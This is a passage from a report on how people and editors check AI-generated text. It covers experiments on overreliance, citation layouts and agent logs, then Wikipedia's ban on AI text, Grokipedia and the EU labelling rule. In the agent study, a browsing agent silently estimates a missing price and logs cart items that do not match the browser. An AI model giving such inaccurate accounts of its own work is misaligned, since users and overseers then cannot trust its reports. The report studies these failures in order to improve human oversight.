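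The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the maze size from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in either, but it led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the hard mazes, where checking without it took the most work.

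Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave 170 new participants the route in words ("left, up, right") and compared them with the people who had seen it highlighted. Those with written directions accepted more wrong suggestions in both medium and hard mazes, and they did no better than people who had no explanation. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighting but took more effort to follow.

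The third experiment instead made errors very easy to spot. Fifteen people saw a highlighted route that turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Another 16 saw a route that stopped at the wall, and they also showed less overreliance than people who saw no route. These groups are very small, and the researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory.

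In the fourth, each of 114 people tried hard mazes at two bonus levels, 1 cent and 50 cents per maze solved. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. This is the clearest evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, because the mazes were equally hard and only the reward changed.

The last experiment measured the effort by how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until the two options were about equally attractive. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth ten cents or less, so each difference came to less than two cents.

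The results fit the direction of Lijo's model, in that people catch more errors when checking is easier and when they have more to lose from a mistake, but they don't show that people check for the best length of time. The stakes were also low, and the explanations always described the AI's route accurately, while real explanations are often inaccurate. A maze has one clear solution that anybody can recognise, unlike many questions about health or benefits.

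### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. They use the maze to illustrate this. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but following a highlighted path and looking for crossed walls is quick. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that can take extremely long to find but only moments to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

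Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that weighed most in a prediction about whether someone will reoffend. A person who reads the list still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence, without an explanation, was enough for people to do better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and one of the five results comes from the maze study itself.

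One of their comparisons resembles the case of search summaries. An AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. Another system wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighting is similar, but the decisive evidence in the review is outside the highlighted passage. A link to the sentence about the bus pass's minimum age has the same weakness, since the residence rule is elsewhere on the page.

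Some claims are hard to verify even with a good explanation. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, showing a path to that exit proves little, because the reader would need the shortest path to each exit to compare them. Fok and Weld conjecture this but do not test it. In public information, the same difficulty arises with any answer that names the cheapest tariff or lists *all* the conditions for a benefit, since a source that supports every word may not show that nothing is missing.

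An explanation can also fail a check even though its conclusion is true. If the AI's route runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. If a page doesn't mention the ferry, the bus pass may or may not be valid there. After a failed check, the reader has to answer the question from scratch.

Verification also requires enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer. Some checks need only common knowledge, such as that a path can't cross a wall, but few people know which medical guideline is current. An explanation that lets a doctor verify an answer in a minute may therefore be useless to a patient.

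### One editor or ten thousand readers

Lijo's model covers one draft and one reviewer. To apply it to public information, suppose the council puts an AI-written paragraph about the bus pass on its website, and 10,000 people read it. The paragraph has a 10% chance of containing an error, which would waste an average of 30 minutes of each reader's time. As before, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair.

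Checking saves time for a single reader only if the probability of an error exceeds 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. The paragraph has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so a reader who considers only their own time does best not to check it, even before considering what readers do in practice. For an editor who considers every reader's time, an undetected error wastes 300,000 minutes. The threshold falls to about 0.002%, and the best checking time is 43.5 minutes.

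| Who checks | Time spent checking and repairing | Expected cost of escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Every reader, for 5 minutes | 939 hours | 184 hours | 1,123 hours |
| One editor, for 43.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

If every reader checks, they waste more time than if nobody does, because they all repeat the same search and more than a third of them would still miss an error. This is the repeated effort that Ma describes, multiplied by 10,000.

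The editor's result is too optimistic because it assumes that enough looking will uncover any error. Suppose one error in ten comes from an outdated source and the editor has no way of noticing it. Readers would lose 50 hours on average to those errors alone. That is a tenth of what they would lose if the text were published without a check, but far more than the editor would save them by spending another hour on the paragraph. For text with many readers, a second source or a colleague who knows the subject is more useful than a longer look at the same page.

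An editor's check can be worthwhile even when a page has few readers. It is worthwhile from the third reader if the error rate is 10%, and from the 18th if the rate is 1%. Most pages on a government website or in an encyclopedia will easily have more than 18 readers.

Checking a search summary usually won't help many readers. Xu and colleagues found that the wording almost always changes from one day to the next, so each version may have only a few readers. Editors can help more people by correcting a source page that thousands of different answers draw on, or by fixing a fault in the system that writes the answers.

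The calculation also assumes that whoever decides on the check cares about readers' time. If someone spends an afternoon on a hopeless application, they lose that time and the company doesn't. In Lijo's original example, an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes, and the threshold is 0.85%. If the publisher loses only a tenth of that time, its threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 5% of drafts contained an error, the publisher would save money by publishing them all unchecked, whereas a reviewer who counted all 600 minutes would spend nearly nine minutes on each draft.

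## Whether readers check, and which aids help them find errors

When a publisher skips the check, only readers can catch an error, and few of them open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, logged in March 2025 by an app they agreed to install. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

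At this rate, if 10,000 people saw a summary with the unsupported claim about the river ferry, about 100 would open a cited page, and not all of them would read it through.

The 1% is an approximation. The app recorded web addresses but not what was on the screen, so the researchers repeated every search in April to see whether Google showed a summary and which pages it cited. Google may have shown the original searcher something else. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, which makes the figure too low if people often opened a fourth. But when a cited page also appeared among the ordinary results, they credited any click on it to the summary, which makes the figure too high.

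Queries that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so the queries themselves might explain the lower click rate. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tested this on the same browsing data. They controlled for the query's length, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's own habits. People still clicked fewer results and ended more sessions when there was a summary, although the gap in clicks was smaller for longer queries. The summaries were not randomly assigned, so the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. The data are from March 2025, and both the use of AI search and the way Google shows links have changed since then.

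### What people say they do

People describe their own checking very differently. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked in an open question whether people check generative AI output, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

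The survey's 75% and Pew's 1% can both be correct, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. For example, both would hold if three-quarters of users each opened a source once in every 75 summaries and the rest never did.

The survey also covered much more than search. It introduced generative AI with the example of an advanced chatbot, and some respondents described work that company rules required them to check. "Checking" could mean reading a text for tone and grammar, comparing it with what they already knew or asking someone else. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. This often involved a new search, which Pew's researchers would have recorded as continuing to use Google. Some respondents may also have overstated how carefully they check, since nobody watched them.

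Respondents' reasons for checking suggest which errors they would miss. Eleven per cent said they check if an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works for absurd mistakes, but a plausible one, such as saying that a bus pass is valid on a ferry, may not look suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out the same danger. Respondents who didn't check said that they trusted the AI, that the task was unimportant or that checking defeated the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Similar considerations of effort and stakes changed people's behaviour in the maze experiments.

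### Moving the sources closer

A service can reduce the effort by putting the sources where people will see them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with the help of a chatbot that searched the web. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same sources in one of four layouts:

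- a closed list that opened with a click
- a card that popped up when the pointer rested on a citation
- an open list below each answer
- a sidebar that placed each source level with the text citing it.

People with the open list moved the pointer over the source cards 27 times on average, and those with the sidebar 24 times, compared with about four or five times in the other two groups. Very little of this led to reading, as people in every layout clicked on sources less than once on average. Clicks were highest for the closed list, at 0.85 per person, and lowest for the pop-up cards, at 0.32, perhaps because the title and snippet on a card seemed enough to people.

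The sidebar also moved people's opinions further towards the proposal they were writing about. A visible source can apparently persuade people who never open it, which is a drawback if the source doesn't support the text.

A second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the four layouts on 372 people, who this time watched a tutorial and had to cite at least four sources in their essays. They opened sources roughly four to five times as often as before, an average of 1.2 times with the pop-up cards and 4.5 times with the closed list. The new task seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout, though the two experiments used different people and the tutorial may have contributed. Participants still spent an average of only 23 to 69 seconds reading sources, depending on the layout, in sessions that typically took 23 minutes.

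He and Liu also had an AI system grade the essays for critical thinking. Compared with the closed list, the sidebar was associated with lower scores when the chatbot gave few citations and higher scores when it gave many. By their rounded estimates, the two layouts have equal scores at around 18 citations. They planted no errors in either experiment, so the results show where people look but don't measure whether they catch errors.

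### Passages compared with an AI's justification

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, planted errors. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each judge 15 AI answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. Every article had the same five questions: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatens the animal, what the main finding was and what the scientists recommend.

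On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had a language model write these to be plausible. According to one article, for example, feeding the predators of a Scottish grouse had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The false answer was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

Three groups of 54 people each had a different aid. The first could open the full article as a PDF and search it. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw a justification written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer whether or not it was right, but for some of the false answers it generated an explanation of why they were wrong. The researchers told participants only that "a different AI" would check the answer and give its reasons.

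The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgments only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
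| Catch rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

To see where the catch rates come from, take 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and suppose that people with the AI justification accept *x* of the wrong ones. They accept 86.5 answers in total, so 86.5 − *x* of these are correct. Their correct judgments are these plus the 30 − *x* wrong answers that they reject:

80.8 = (86.5 − *x*) + (30 − *x*).

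They therefore miss about 18 of the 30 errors and catch only about 12. Their overall score still looks respectable because most answers were correct. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, but on the wrong answers alone, people with the justification did significantly worse than either of the other groups. The smaller difference between 74% and 81% may be due to chance.

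Both aids saved time because nobody had to search an article, but the paragraphs left more of the judgment to the person. Someone given three paragraphs still has to compare them with the answer, and would easily notice if the answer was Canada but the paragraphs gave Scotland. The justification already included a conclusion, and its readers had no article to check it against. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information usually help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make them worse at noticing errors.

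The justification also raised people's trust in the AI that wrote the original answers, to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the article and 4.3 for people given the passages. But people given the justification trusted it no more than the other groups trusted their own aids.

People who used the justification instead of the passages spent about 13 minutes less per 100 answers but missed 12 more errors. If each of those errors wasted much more than a minute of anyone's time, more time would be lost than saved. However, people who used the passages rejected about ten more correct answers per 100 and would have had to look those up again.

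For short facts, such as the place of the study, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged answers significantly more accurately than people with the justification, and those with the passages came in between. Three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary draws on. The experiment did not test omissions or outdated sources, because each false answer contradicted an article that was taken as correct.

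### Showing an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting a series of websites. Some agents show a record of those steps so that users can spot where something went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

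In the first study, the display showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, the live browser and a series of screenshots. One task was to find out how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one, which was the most common error. Only three people noticed this, and none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is.

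Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, and some accepted it without question. One was ordering a pizza and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. People using it recognised 65%, but took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. The study used different tasks for each display, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained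 that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can choose the right website and then misread it.

For the last study, the researchers built the list of requirements into the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

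People with the new display found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average rather than 271. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that this gain came from people no longer rejecting two correct answers. With either display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still received a green check mark. The sample was very small. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between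 the displays.

### Warnings

Services can add a notice that AI can make mistakes at almost no cost. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in several invented notices. "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5. People probably learned little from the second phrase, since 70% of respondents already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some wanted to know how to check the results, or which subjects were less reliable. These reactions show which wording people like, but not whether they would follow the instruction.

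A fixed notice appears beside both correct and incorrect answers, so it can't help a reader choose which ones to check. At best, it keeps readers from overestimating the AI's accuracy in general. Even then, they may not check anything. Lijo's AI reviewer mostly acknowledged the warning and then looked nothing up.

Expressing doubt about a particular answer may be more useful. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues on AI answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". People who saw these phrases trusted the AI less and gave more accurate answers themselves. For this to work in a public service, the system would have to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

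A notice makes it easier for a service to say that the reader should have checked. But if people open a cited source on only about 1% of visits, telling them to verify the answer leaves the checking to people who mostly don't do it, at least not by following the links. Kelley and colleagues mostly suggest better wording, but they too are wary of placing too much of the burden on users.

### From paid participants to ordinary readers

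None of the aids that these researchers tested on AI answers clearly helped people catch more errors than they did with the full source. Retrieved passages came closest, keeping the catch rate at least roughly level and cutting the time by more than a quarter. The linked list of requirements made people faster and more confident, and the AI justification made them faster but much worse at finding errors. The best evidence that an aid can raise the catch rate still comes from the hard mazes, where the highlighted route showed a wrong answer as a line through a wall. The nearest equivalent in text is a passage that visibly contradicts the answer.

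These catch rates are almost certainly higher than ordinary readers would achieve. Irons and colleagues paid people $12 an hour to judge answers and gave them evidence that always settled the question. When a participant barely used the aid for an article, they excluded that article, and they replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their 74% is therefore the catch rate among people who look at the source. If only 1% of readers open a source and 74% of those catch the error, fewer than 1% of all readers catch it this way.

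Under these conditions, a better aid for the few who click makes hardly any difference, because raising their catch rate from 74% to 81% would help fewer than one additional reader in a thousand. Getting more people to look would help far more. If a service printed the relevant passage beside the answer, a fifth of readers compared the two, and 81% of those readers caught the error, about 16% of all readers would catch it. The one-fifth figure is an assumption. He and Liu found that people move the pointer over source text already on the screen, but nobody has shown that people catch errors by glancing at it this way.

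The ranking of the aids is more likely than the rates to hold outside the studies. A reader in a hurry has even more reason than a paid participant to accept a justification that saves them from checking. Professional reviewers might be more resistant, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators would be less inclined to accept an AI's reasons. Familiarity with AI gives limited protection, since the technology company's employees all had some experience with agents and still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

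## Editorial review before publication

Few readers open a source, so an editor's check before publication matters a great deal. Checking is slow, and on Wikipedia unpaid volunteers do it. In 2025 and 2026 they argued over how much time they should spend on AI drafts.

### Why checking a draft can take longer than writing one

Suppose a volunteer has an AI-written draft of a Wikipedia article about a county's bus services, with ten cited sources. The volunteer first opens every source, because language models sometimes invent references. Next, they compare each claim with the page cited for it, even if the claim sounds right. Then they look for omissions, such as a residence rule that is in a cited page but not in the draft. They also check sources that the draft doesn't cite, which may be newer or better.

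Checking that citations are real is only the first step, because a real source may not support the text that cites it. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, has followed AI-written contributions since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its review, explains that staff spot-checked newcomers' work mainly to make sure that the citations were real. In January 2026, the organisation warned against pasting AI text into Wikipedia because the cited sources often did not support the text.

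People who write from sources know which passage each sentence came from. Someone who checks an AI draft has to read the same pages and then work out the connections. The times in this table are assumptions, for an article with 30 atomic claims, of which three are unsupported:

| Task | Writing from sources | Checking an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ten sources | 30 minutes | None |
| Reading them | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
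| Writing the text | 40 minutes | None |
| Matching 30 claims to passages | None | 30 minutes |
| Replacing three unsupported claims | None | 30 minutes |
| Total | 130 minutes | 120 minutes |

If three of the 30 claims are unsupported, which is close to the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in search overviews, the draft saves ten minutes. If four are unsupported, it saves no time. At the rate that Agnoli and colleagues estimated for health questions, about 13 would be unsupported, and the check would take 220 minutes.

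The second column also understates the time needed to check an AI draft, because it leaves out the search for sources that the AI system missed. If that search takes as long as finding sources from the start, checking takes 150 minutes even with only three unsupported claims. An AI draft saves much more time if the editor skips the reading, but the draft then goes unchecked.

### How English Wikipedia came to bar AI text

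Most changes to Wikipedia appear as soon as a contributor saves them, so the only person who reviews an AI-written passage before publication is often the one who pasted it in. Other volunteers deal with whatever that person missed.

The first big dispute began in June 2025, when the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, started testing its own AI-generated summaries of articles. Editors objected at once, partly because they feared that AI errors would make readers stop trusting the encyclopedia. One editor called it a "ghastly idea". The foundation halted the trial the same month but remained interested in other uses of AI.

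In August, the community turned to contributors' own AI text and allowed some AI-written pages to be deleted quickly, without the usual discussion, which can leave a bad article online for a week. The rule is titled "LLM-generated pages without human review" (LLM stands for large language model). Typical evidence is a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user, such as one that introduces "your Wikipedia article". Anyone who had read the page before saving it would have removed that sentence, so it is good evidence that nobody read the page first. This evidence is missing when a contributor deletes the sentence but checks nothing else.

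The first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models told editors not to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles. The community adopted this version on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted it on his blog.

On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a much broader version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. It bars contributors from using them to "generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that the resulting text often violates several of the site's core content policies. There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language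 editions, under separate guidance.

*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, while Quartz reported a vote of 40 to 2. The guideline gives no tally and refers to consensus, which is how the community settles such questions. Even 42 people are a tiny share of those who edit the site. Other language editions make their own rules on AI text, as German Wikipedia did in February 2026.

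### Editors' time against useful help

The main argument for the ban is that AI lets contributors pass their work on to others. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which people put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to "clean up after them". That arrangement worked when writing a plausible article took longer than spotting a bad one. Now a contributor can repeatedly spend a minute producing a draft that takes a volunteer two hours to check. One reviewer of new articles complained in 2025 of a constant flood of terrible AI drafts. By the following March, more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a statement in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

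A ban helps only if editors can recognise AI text, which is hard, according to the guideline. Some people naturally write in a similar style, so stylistic signs alone do not justify sanctions. Editors should instead consider whether the text complies with the content policies and look at the contributor's recent edits. To apply the ban fairly, they may therefore have to check the text against its sources, which is work the ban was meant to save them.

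Automatic detectors can miss AI-written text and wrongly flag human writing. In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles were written with AI. Suppose a detector flagged 90% of those 150 articles and 2% of the other 2,850. It would flag 135 articles correctly and 57 by mistake, so about three in ten of its flags would be wrong. Wikipedia's own software is more cautious. Since 24 September 2026, the English edition's editing tool has warned people who paste text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot. This shouldn't produce many false alarms, but it will miss anybody who retypes the text or removes the hidden data first.

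The ban on AI text may still save time once an editor is suspicious, because the editor can remove a whole passage instead of having to repair each faulty claim. A few citations that don't support their sentences, together with a similar pattern in the contributor's other edits, can justify the removal.

The other objection is that a ban also stops people who would have checked the text properly. In 2023, the community rejected a ban as too harsh because AI made some editors more productive, and Wiki Education reported that experienced editors found AI useful for starting drafts. The loss is real but probably modest when every claim needs a source, because a contributor who does all the checking saves little time. The guideline is about article text, and Wiki Education's training still encourages editors to use AI to find gaps in articles and look for sources.

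The exception for copyediting fits this reasoning. An editor who has asked for smoother wording can compare the two versions sentence by sentence and needs to reopen a source only if the meaning has changed. The guideline warns that a language model may change more than the editor requested and leave a sentence that its source no longer supports. Translation is harder to check because, according to Quartz, editors have to know the original language well enough to confirm the result.

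### Grokipedia: an AI system as author and editor

Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, took the opposite course when it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, on 27 October 2025 with over 800,000 articles. The company's language model, Grok, wrote some of them, and others came from Wikipedia, some almost word for word. Musk said the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and make changes. By early 2026, the site had more than 5.6 million articles.

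Readers can check these articles, but nobody can edit them directly. Readers with an account can suggest corrections, but under the normal process only Grok can approve or decline them. Grok also makes changes on its own initiative. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that suggestions from AI had overtaken those from people in December 2025 and made up more than three-quarters of all proposed changes. When a suggestion comes from AI, the same system may have written the article, proposed the change and approved it.

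Researchers who compared heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts found that Grokipedia's were substantially longer and had fewer references for their length, which makes them harder for readers to check. Other studies found that Grokipedia cited sources with very low credibility, including neo-Nazi forums.

In November 2025, the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact examined passages where Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia. It found unsourced claims and citations to sources that did not exist. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added one line, which claimed that her father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017. An editor could tell from the dates alone that the citation was wrong. Journalists and researchers tend to pick entries that look bad, so examples like this show that gross errors get past Grok,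 but not how often. Comparing error rates would require checking random samples from both encyclopedias against the same evidence.

The correction process has also been unreliable. A major rewrite on 14 March 2026 broke the links between some accepted corrections and the passages they referred to, and the site then listed those corrections as rejected. About a week later, the site stopped implementing readers' suggestions, and in late April Grok stopped both reviewing suggestions and making its own changes. Updates resumed in September, and version 0.3 appeared on the 30th. A reader who reported an error in April might have waited five months for any action, whereas on Wikipedia they could usually have corrected the article themselves.

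These errors can spread beyond Grokipedia. In January 2026, journalists found that Google's AI Overviews and several chatbots were citing the site, mostly in answers to obscure questions. A person who follows such a citation is checking one AI-generated explanation against another. Grokipedia's visibility in Google fell sharply in February.

### What a named checker adds

A publisher can have a person check each AI-generated item and put their name to it, which is a middle course between barring AI text and leaving the review to an AI system. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this arrangement in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. They distinguish three jobs that the checker does: screening, which removes errors before readers see them; signalling, because the name shows readers that an identifiable person has looked at the text; and labour,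 because the checker does work that would otherwise fall to each reader.

In 2024/25, the lecturer for the macroeconomics half of the course uploaded the course documents to NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates material from a chosen set of sources. Each week it produced a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions with answers, and a study guide with a quiz. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course documents and had the tool redo whatever was vague or didn't fit. Students then received the material with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the assistant's name. They had nothing comparable in the microeconomics half, which came first, and the previous year's students had nothing comparable in either half.

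One exam covered both halves, with 50 marks for each. There were 85 students in each year:

| | Average mark, 2023/24 | Average mark, 2024/25 | Below 30 marks, 2023/24 | Below 30 marks, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 students | 16 students |
| Second half (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 students | 9 students |

Dang and Nguyen estimate the effect by subtracting the change in the first half from the change in the second. The average fell by 1.61 marks in the first half and rose by 0.73 in the second, an advantage of 2.34 marks. The number of students below 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class grade, fell by 11 in one half and rose by 10 in the other, a difference of 21 students, or 24.7% of a class of 85. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students.

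A large part of both results comes from the first half getting worse. The comparison works only if the second half would have declined as much without the materials, and one earlier year of data is not enough to show that. An easier macroeconomics paper is an unlikely explanation, because the examiner drafted the 2024/25 exam alongside the previous year's, before the materials existed. But students may have spent less time revising the half that had no new materials. The average effect also depends on very few students. Without the five lowest scorers from the earlier year's second half, it falls to 1.56 marks and is no longer statistically significant, while the difference at the 30-mark boundary stays above 20 percentage points.

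Dang and Nguyen propose that weaker students benefit most when somebody else does the checking, because they know least about the subject and so find it hardest to spot errors. This is plausible, but no group received the same materials unchecked, so the podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students just as much without the teaching assistant. There is also no count of errors in the first drafts or the final versions, so the share that the assistant caught is unknown.

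The evidence about signalling comes from notes of conversations with 36 students. Several had expected the AI to make things up and were reassured by a name they knew. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to use the material without ending their scrutiny, and one student reported becoming more critical. But another stopped listening for mistakes and relaxed once she learned about the check, and a third was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. Relaxing is reasonable if the check was thorough, but students can't tell from the label whether it was. Dang and Nguyen recognise this danger, especially if the amount of AI material grows faster than the time available to check it.

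The assistant estimated that generating and checking a week's materials took her about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking, or two and a half hours for all five weeks. That is 1.8 minutes per student, and it would be half a minute in a class of 300. The check was probably fairly quick, because listening to the podcast at normal speed takes ten of the 30 minutes. She could work this fast partly because she taught the course and every claim was supposed to come from a small set of documents. A Wikipedia editor has neither advantage when checking a draft on an unfamiliar subject whose sources could be anywhere.

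### The labelling rule in the EU

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose when AI has generated or altered it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule is separate from Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

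The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. Text generated before that date needs no label. Some companies have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of their existing AI systems, but this delay does not apply to the visible label on published text.

In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. The term covers health, consumer safety and public services, including at local level, so a council's AI-written paragraph about bus passes would probably qualify. The Commission interprets "published" more narrowly, excluding a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The exclusion may also apply to a search overview written for a single query. Companies that supply chatbots must still make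 sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

The guidelines require review by one or more people with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or approving a text after a cursory look is not enough. Automated review doesn't count either, so a process like Grokipedia's would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, for example by rewriting an approved article for a phone app.

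Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. Its final version appeared on 10 June, and the Commission judged it adequate on 8 July. Signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication, and media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. But Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that regulators can still examine what a publisher does in practice.

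Readers cannot tell a thorough check from a cursory one, because both result in a page without a label. With 1,000 drafts, an error rate of 10% and the search times from Lijo's example, a reviewer who spends 12.3 minutes on each draft needs 205 hours and misses about 8 errors. One who spends a minute on each needs 17 hours and misses about 82. If both reviewers' publishers claim the exemption, the second saves 188 hours of work and avoids a label that might put readers off. A third publisher that checks nothing and admits it has to display the label, even though its text contains about 100 errors, only slightly more than the second's 82.

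The second publisher is breaking the law, since the guidelines rule out cursory approval. It risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, if it is a small or medium-sized business). Anyone can complain to the authorities, but an error doesn't prove that the review was inadequate, because careful reviewers miss some errors too. The guidelines describe what a reviewer must do but set no minimum time or catch rate, and readers can't tell from the published page how long the review took or what share of errors it caught.

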